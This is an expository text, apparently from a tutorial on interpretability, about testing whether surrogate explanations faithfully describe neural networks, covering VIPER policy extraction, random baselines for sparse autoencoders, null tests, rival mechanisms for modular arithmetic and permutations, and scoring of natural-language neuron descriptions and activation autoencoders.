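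They also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, which helps to explain why a coefficient changes. If its sign varies between samples at the same radius, the samples are too small to determine the sign. If the sign is stable at each radius but differs between radii, the network behaves differently over the wider region. A validator should therefore report how fidelity and the coefficients change with the radius, and test some inputs just outside the stated region.

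### Imitating a controller

Testing becomes harder when a surrogate's outputs affect its later inputs, as they do when the surrogate is a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state of a game or machine. A tree that imitates a network's policy will sometimes choose a different action from the network, which may lead to a state the network would never have reached. The fitting data contain no examples of such states, so the tree is likely to make further errors.

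An older method called DAgger addresses this by letting the tree play. It records the states the tree reaches, looks up the action the network would have taken in each, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds on DAgger with an algorithm called VIPER, which changes what the tree is fitted to match.

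Plain agreement with the network is the wrong target for a surrogate policy because it can favor a policy that earns nothing. For example, a player starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward lies to the left, but the player must turn down at one particular junction to collect it. At the right-hand end is a reward smaller by less than one unit. The network goes left and turns at the junction. A policy of always going left agrees with the network in every state except that junction, but earns nothing. A policy of always going right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

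VIPER therefore gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions a. V(s) is the total future reward if the network controls every step from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the player takes action a once and the network then takes over. The weight is thus the cost of the worst possible action in that state. If a wrong move costs 50 points in one state and 0.1 in another, VIPER samples the first 500 times as often when it fits the tree. The tree then uses more of its limited number of questions on states where a mistake is expensive.

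VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger with plain agreement in the video game Pong, where Bastani and colleagues described each state by the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. The network scored a perfect 21. To match it, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final answers), while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

The weighting also allows a stronger guarantee. When a single wrong action can forfeit all later reward, DAgger's guarantee allows a total loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. With VIPER's weighting, the bound grows only linearly, provided that the surrogate is accurate in the critical states. The proof covers a version of the method for simpler model classes, and VIPER adapts that version to trees without the same guarantee.

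Garrido-Merchán's work shows that a disagreement rate alone guarantees little. If no reward exceeds R in size and each step counts 1% less than the one before, a disagreement rate of ε guarantees only that the loss in total discounted reward is at most 20,000Rε. No two policies can differ by more than 200R, so this bound is uninformative unless ε is below 1%. Weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses gave a bound that was typically about 13,700 times tighter and was informative in all 15 training runs. The calculation covered all 16,944 states of a small game, and covering every state is impossible for most real tasks.

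A tree can earn as much reward as the network without describing how the network chooses its actions. In one balancing task, a tree with a single question earned the maximum reward, as the network did, but this is little evidence that the tree explains the network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that when trees must be small, methods that optimise a tree directly for the task can do much better than VIPER. Such a tree may be the better controller, but it isn't built to imitate the network. For someone who wants to explain the network, reward is useful for checking which disagreements matter, but it still has to be reported alongside the agreement in each group of states.

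### Searching for failures

Random tests can miss a rare failure even when they run for a long time. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to produce a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it got the maximum score in ordinary play. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, to look for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail from that position, so the tree and the network also disagreed there.

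After Bastani and colleagues added one question to the tree, the solver proved that no losing positions remained. Each search took under five seconds. The proof applies only to the tree, and they say they cannot know whether the network fails from other positions. Exact searches are much harder for networks. In a related test on ordinary Pong, they measured how far a state could change before the chosen action changed. For the tree, this took under three seconds at each of five states. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds at four states and had not finished after an hour at the fifth.

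A validator who cannot search exactly can still look for inputs with a large residual by changing an input step by step and keeping the changes that increase the residual. In the toy network, this search finds the trigger at once if it can change t, but never finds it if it varies only x₁ and x₂.

### A surrogate inside a population

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, apply several of these tests in turn to a surrogate. Their agents occupy positions on a circle. For each agent at each step, a language model receives the other agents' relative positions and outputs whether the agent moves forward, stays or moves back. A run with 17 agents and 100 steps needs 1,700 calls, so they tried to replace the language model with a surrogate. The surrogate predicts the probabilities of the three actions from 15 numbers describing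 the other agents' positions.

The first version of the surrogate met the criteria set for held-out inputs, which came from the same artificial arrangements of agents as the fitting data. It was then tested by replay, which compares the surrogate's and the language model's responses to states taken from real runs. In 30 of these states the language model always moved, but the surrogate gave staying an average probability of 13%. If all 17 agents were in such states, the surrogate would wrongly make about two stay at each step. The surrogate was right about a different kind of state, in which the other agents form two equal and opposite groups and the language model stays.

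Ezaki and colleagues revised the surrogate to handle balanced states separately from all others. They had used replay to guide the revision, so replay could no longer serve as an independent test. They therefore froze the new version and compared it with 44 new runs of the language model, with 9 or 17 agents and new settings for how far each action moves an agent. These runs took 55,600 calls.

| Measure (each on a scale from 0 to 1) | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
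|---|---|---|
| Share of agents moving | 0.057 | 0.035 to 0.080 |
| Probability of staying | 0.061 | 0.037 to 0.084 |
| Final alignment of the agents | 0.013 | 0.004 to 0.023 |

The revised version improved the averages but was not better on every endpoint. The first two measures also overlap heavily, since an agent that does not stay must move. Final alignment, the collective result the surrogate was meant to predict, improved much less. Correcting a specific error in individual choices did not fully explain how the population behaves.

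Ezaki and colleagues stopped work on two other surrogates before this stage. These imitated the language model's responses to the same positions presented as a table of 24 numbers, with a different table format for each surrogate. Both did well on held-out artificial inputs. For one format, every state from the running populations exactly matched a fitting example on the numbers the surrogate used. Yet only 5.3% of the 1,430 states in the main group had enough support for a reliable prediction. For 64.4%, the language model had responded inconsistently to the most similar fitting examples. For the other 30.3%, it had mostly moved in the similar examples but tended to stay put when given the state itself. The surrogate's inputs may have lacked something that affected the language model's choice, but the researchers could not rule out sampling noise or changes to the model during the study.

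## Comparing the fit with random baselines and rival explanations

Many explanations of neural networks rest on an argument from fit to mechanism: the surrogate fits the network well, so the network works the way the surrogate does. How much a good fit proves depends on how likely it would be if the network worked some other way. If M is the claim that the network follows the surrogate's steps, Bayes' rule gives

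odds of M given the fit = prior odds of M × P(fit | M) / P(fit | not M).

Suppose a surrogate with the right steps would fit this well 90% of the time. If a surrogate with the wrong steps would fit this well only 1% of the time, the fit multiplies the odds that the steps are right by 90. If a surrogate with the wrong steps would fit this well 80% of the time, the fit multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

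Nobody can calculate P(fit | not M) for a real network, but two comparisons give an idea of its size. It is high if a meaningless surrogate, such as one with random parts, fits nearly as well as the proposed one, or if many rival explanations that describe different steps fit equally well.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random weights. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active at once.

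In the more realistic version of this test, some features were active up to 20,000 times as often as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common features. When every feature was equally common, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different small sets of directions add up to nearly the same activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations from the wrong directions.

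The exception was the TopK design, which recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common and 43% when their frequencies varied. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active features. The other designs enforce sparsity less strictly, so training can reach more alternative solutions. TopK did not show this advantage on a real language model, where TopK SAEs with random parts again scored close to fully trained ones.

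For the tests on real models, they trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions. The first had feature directions fixed at random. The second could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In the third, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stayed random, and training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the feature directions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

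| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of predicting a concept from one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concepts included a review's sentiment and a text's language. Random guessing would score 0.50. The editing test transfers feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The fourth measure, covered in the next section, was how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on this measure, and the version kept near its random start scored 0.88.

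These results weaken the argument from fit, but no handicapped version came close to the trained ones on every measure. Fixing the directions completely reduced the explained variance by a third. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting concepts in 21 of the comparisons and at editing facts in 20.

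The version with the best overall results is also only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a part set by training. This part alone can give the direction a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the trained part to about 10%. At 0.95, the SAE still explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.64 on concepts and 0.68 on editing.

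The baselines are most useful for checking the measures themselves. On a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so that test could not distinguish learned features from random ones there. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the runs with different random seeds, and examining the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. A report that an SAE explains 85% of the variance should also state that random directions explain 57%.

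### Randomised networks

A validator can also apply the same method to a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Several methods for explaining neural networks likewise produce plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

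The proposed remedy is a null test. The validator applies the method to the real network and to B randomised copies, and counts the number n of copies on which it scores at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + n)/(B + 1).

If 2 of 100 randomised copies match the real network's score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the real score.

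*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words, and a probe can read it from their output.

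The conclusion a null test supports depends on which parts of the network are randomised. To test whether the model Pythia-160m represents geography, experimenters kept the learned embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input) and randomised only the later layers. Linear probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of places. Probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%, significantly less than probes on the trained model's final layers. This null isolates what the trained layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would test whether the network as a whole had learned any geography.

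Null tests do not catch every error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the sample or random seed | Repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | Even the best surrogate of the chosen kind fits badly | Reporting the remaining error |
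| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Allowing fewer kinds of explanation, or making more targeted interventions |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The score measures something other than what the claim is about | Null tests |

A surrogate can fit the real network better than any randomised one even if many other explanations also fit the real network. Finding out whether such explanations exist requires searching for them.

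### How many explanations fit a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for rival explanations in networks small enough to allow it. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is (A or B) and not (A and B). Another is (A and not B) or (B and not A). These formulas give the same output for every input, but their intermediate values can differ. When both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second.

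Méloux and colleagues took a network with six hidden neurons and listed the 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

A search in the opposite direction started with two candidate formulas and looked for places in the network that might carry out their steps. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Each match had passed a test that swaps internal values between inputs, so the ambiguity also affects methods that intervene on the network, not just those that observe it.

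Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with formulas. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

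XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise that the experimenters added. A perfect match on those four yes-or-no answers rules out 15 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but it doesn't show what steps the network takes. A surrogate for a network with a richer task has more opportunities to fail. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

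They also discuss whether it matters that an explanation is unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. A claim about the network's mechanism requires more than reliable prediction or control, because the two formulas for XOR cannot both describe the steps the network takes.

### Adding on a clock

Researchers have also disagreed over rival explanations of networks that were believed to be fully understood. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles.

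A 12-hour clock shows the method on a smaller scale. To add 9 and 5, the network would place them at 270° and 150°. It can obtain the cosine and sine of the combined angle from those of the two separate angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These values correspond to 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and 60°, which gives 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

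With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would get almost the same score. The network therefore used five circles, on which successive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer next to it about −2.

For every pair of inputs, the network produces 113 logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, or about 1.44 million in all. The first evidence was that a weighted sum of five cosine terms, one for each circle, explained 95% of the variance in these logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing every frequency except these five slightly improved them.

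In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the clock and described a rival that some similar networks use instead. The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but uses their midpoint. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre of the dial to 7 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock, so the network can compute the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that training settings can determine which kind of mechanism a network learns.

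The two algorithms differ in how the strength of the output depends on the inputs. In the clock, the scores depend only on the sum. In the pizza, they are also multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is

|cos((a − b)/2)|,

where a and b are the angles of the two numbers. The pairs 7 + 7, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 all give 2 o'clock, but the pizza's scores shrink from full strength to 87% and then 50%. For 10 + 4 the midpoint is the centre of the dial, and the circle gives no answer at all, which is one reason to use several circles. A validator can therefore distinguish the algorithms by holding the sum fixed and varying the difference. Zhong and colleagues used a measure of this kind.

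Variance explained separates the clock and pizza algorithms less well. The clock's formula, fitted to an ideal pizza network, would explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in the logits. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues measured is too high for a pure pizza network, but the formula would still explain about 97% if the outputs were an equal mixture of the two algorithms.

Researchers still use frequency analysis as evidence for this kind of mechanism. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies it to an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. It measures how much of the signal each frequency carries, then checks whether the combined terms follow the trigonometric formulas for addition. The second check matters because clock and pizza networks can both concentrate their signal on a few frequencies.

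An unsuitable mathematical description can also hide a simple explanation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies about equally, and did not attempt a complete explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the apparent complexity comes from analysing multiplication with frequencies suited to addition.

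Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if each number is written as a power of the same base. For example, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 4 = 3⁴ and 5 = 3⁵. Their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³ because the powers repeat every six steps. Dividing 3³ = 27 by 7 leaves remainder 6, as does dividing 4 × 5 = 20. When the study arranged the numbers by their exponents, the network again used only a few frequencies. A surrogate may therefore need many terms because the terms were poorly chosen, even when the network's method is simple.

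### Multiplying permutations with matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock explanation to networks that multiply permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of items, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Their main network had one hidden layer and learned to multiply pairs of the 120 permutations of five items.

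They concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the result with every possible answer. In the simplest version, the matrix has a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends item j to place i, and 0 elsewhere. For example, if the right-hand permutation, which acts first, sends 5 to 2, and the left-hand one sends 2 to 1, the product matrix has a 1 in row 1 and column 5, so it sends 5 to 1. The network mainly used 4 × 4 matrices that carry the same information. With these matrices, an answer's score is the number of items it sends to the correct place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and wrong answers score at most 2.

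This formula, together with a term for a permutation's parity (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps), explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Predicting with only these two terms lowered the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also removed the directions in the network's hidden layer that correspond to the 4 × 4 matrix of the product. These directions held only 11% of the variance in the neurons concerned, but removing them raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

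Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the network sorts permutations into cosets, sets such as "all permutations that send 5 to 1", and never multiplies matrices. One type of neuron adds a number for each of the two permutations:

| Number k | Added if the left-hand permutation sends k to 1 | Added if the right-hand permutation sends 5 to k |
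|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If the right-hand permutation sends 5 to 2 and the left-hand one sends 2 to 1, the neuron adds −2 and 2 and gets 0. The sum is 0 exactly when the product sends 5 to 1. If the left-hand permutation sends 4 to 1 instead, the sum is −4. The neuron also outputs 0 for negative sums, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed, which outputs 4 in this case. Both neurons output 0 only when the product sends 5 to 1. Twenty-five such tests, one for each item and place, identify the permutation.

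Variance explained in the logits cannot distinguish the coset method from the matrix method. If the final layer adds one point for every item that an answer sends to the correct place, the two methods produce the same scores, apart from a constant. Removing the directions that carry the product does not distinguish them either, because the network needs the product however it computes it.

Individual neurons provided the evidence that did bear on the difference. An arbitrary mixture of the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix could take up to 120 values, one for each permutation. Stander and colleagues looked at the values that each permutation contributes before the neuron discards negative sums. Almost every neuron had only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. They measured this by dividing the variance within cosets by the total variance, a ratio that is 0 when the cosets determine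 the value completely. They then tested the proposed circuit's properties with causal experiments.

The coset explanation accounts for a detail that the matrix explanation does not predict, which is evidence for the coset explanation in these networks. Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to understand why the two analyses of the same model diverged. Another way to compare the explanations is to prove how accurately each predicts the network's performance, as discussed in the section on bounding the remaining error.

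### The same answers for different reasons

Large language models are too complex for anyone to list the rival explanations, but the deletion test described earlier can show whether two models depend on the same parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* applied it to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, using 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For every question, the experimenters recorded each model's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds.

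For each pair of models, the experimenters computed the squared correlation between the models' answers and between the effects of deleting sentences from the input. The median was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects. Measurement error does not explain the gap, since repeated measurements of the same effects had a squared correlation of at least 0.91. When the experimenters deleted single words instead, the figure for the effects fell to 0.17. A model that predicts another's answers well may therefore be poor at predicting which parts of the input affected them.

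However, much of the agreement on answers came from the models getting the same questions right. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 3 when the true answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no", with independent random variation of standard deviation 2. Their log-odds then have a squared correlation of (9/13)², or 0.48, over all questions, even though they are unrelated within each group. The experimenters therefore split the questions by the true answer and then kept only those that both models had answered correctly.

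| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on the effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "Yes", both models correct | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "No", both models correct | 0.20 | 0.51 |

When both models were right, the importance they gave each sentence matched more closely than their confidence did. This doesn't mean that correct answers make models reason alike, because keeping only correct answers removes the contrast between "yes" and "no" and narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation between answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* presents this comparison as a diagnostic to report alongside the overall figures.

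The study also shows why a surrogate's success rate should be compared with a simple baseline. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence with the greatest influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing by word overlap would have succeeded 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the remaining questions, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time.

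### When a good fit does rule out rivals

Defenders of the argument from fit can reply that a surrogate's good fit is informative even if other explanations are possible, because it rules out most conceivable explanations, which would fit badly. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point about modular addition, where it is surprising that five terms reproduce so many logits.

Comparison with random baselines supports the researchers' choice of five frequencies. Five randomly chosen directions would explain about 0.0003% of the variance in 1.44 million logits. The researchers chose their frequencies after looking at the network, but there are only about 3.8 million ways to choose five from the 56 available, and the best of that many random sets of five directions would still explain less than 0.01%.

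A more demanding rival is a table of correct answers, which assigns one score to the right answer and another to all the wrong ones. Its top answer would always match the network's, but if the network were an ideal clock with five equally weighted circles, the table would explain only 9% of the variance in its logits. The clock's formula also predicts the network's scores for wrong answers, and a measured fit of 95% is strong evidence against the table.

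The reply works when the surrogate has few adjustable parts and the rivals predict different outputs. It fails for matrices and cosets because both explanations predict the same scores, so no further output data could distinguish them. SAEs are difficult because they are so flexible. The feature directions of the Gemma SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested have about 170 million adjustable numbers, compared with five in the clock's formula, and random directions already explain more than half of the variance.

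## Validating explanations written in words

A description such as "this neuron responds to days of the week" acts as a surrogate when a reader uses it to predict how active the neuron will be on new text. The reader is usually a language model, because a network has too many neurons for people to check by hand. The accuracy of the predictions depends on the reader as well as the description, since a weak reader can misapply a good description.

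### Scoring descriptions by correlation

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) was the largest early test of this kind, covering all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. GPT-2 XL processed 50,000 texts, and for each neuron, GPT-4 read the 20 texts that activated it most and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on evaluation texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

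More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. The researchers also searched that layer for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718. Part of that gain comes from the search itself, which adjusted each direction to raise its score.

Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, as an earlier section explained. OpenAI's researchers had a stricter test, which puts the predicted activations into the network and measures how far its output probabilities move:

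score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation).

D is the average divergence between the network's original output probabilities and those it gives after the replacement. A description scores 0 if it does no better than holding the neuron at its average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the study mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar text, because they describe only a correlation. The descriptions also leave out what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

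### Precision, recall and causal effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether those passages fit the description.

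The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions (precision). Only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons fit the descriptions (recall). One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in a test sentence, but active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores. The original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. Even so, this result is no reason to trust a description that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8.

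The original scores missed these errors because each was based on only ten text samples, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description predicts is wrong. The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random samples. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

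They also tested whether the described neurons affect the output. In one kind of test, the network completes "The year after 2023 is" with chosen neurons set to the values they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the network should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 scores did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words did much better, so the test could detect causal effects.

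Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". If a description reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", a reader cannot tell whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. Before testing a description in ordinary language, a validator can at least write down which examples it includes and excludes.

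### Replacing part of a network with sentences

If descriptions of features were good enough, a model that reads them could do part of the network's computation. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder for the block, with 32,768 features of which 32 were active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, then read each description together with a passage of text and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. This took about 327 million ratings for 10,000 passages. Paulo and Belrose turned the ratings into activations, passed them through the rest of the transcoder and measured the network's loss.

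The rewritten network predicted text about as well as a version of Pythia trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the block's output to zero hurt its predictions about as much. Even with the transcoder's real activations, the network only matched a version trained on about 25% of the data, so the transcoder itself caused part of the loss.

The sentences made the results even worse, mainly by producing false positives. The predictions had a specificity of around 80%, meaning that they marked about 80% of inactive features as inactive. Each position has 32 active features and 32,736 inactive ones, so the other 20% amounts to about 6,500 false positives. A specificity of 99% would still leave more than 300, and reducing them to about 32 would take 99.9%. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature was predicted to be active as often as it really was. This removed many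 false positives but also many correct predictions. Without the rescaling, the network performed as if it had barely been trained.

A description can do well in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples and still be useless as a replacement for the feature. A validator should test it on data where the feature is as common as it is in practice. The validator should also compare the results with random baselines, since SAEs kept close to random directions earned nearly the same description scores as fully trained ones.

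### Natural language autoencoders

The descriptions so far each cover one neuron or feature on all inputs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes everything in the activations at one position of one text. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). Chalnev independently developed a closely related method and reports in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that its outputs are often plausible but usually guesses about the surrounding text.

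An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word, and it writes four or five short passages about that activation. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

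‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is the explanation and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more likely when they lead to smaller errors.

Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor starts with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study, so the reconstructions still missed 20% to 40% of the variance.

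The loss does not require an explanation to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's initial style also helps keep the text readable.

### What the explanations get right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the explanations still carry information. Performance on five tests with known answers, such as classifying the source text, improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on classification. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, which suggests the two parts were not passing information through a hidden code. The explanations also generally agreed with SAE features.

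But the explanations contain many false details. Given a couplet about a carrot, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than specific ones. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, given text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

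Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a reader with only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. So an explanation can be useful as a whole even when most of its claims are unsupported.

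Results differ on whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, an index combining unsupported claims and writing faults rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The two studies used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In both studies, a higher FVE did not come with fewer false claims.

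The FVE can also fail to reward useful information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. An explanation that narrows these to left or right is informative, but the two remaining directions still average to zero, as all four did, so the reconstructor's best expected error stays the same. The researchers propose a different training signal that does reward such information, and it slowed the growth in unsupported claims but did not stop it.

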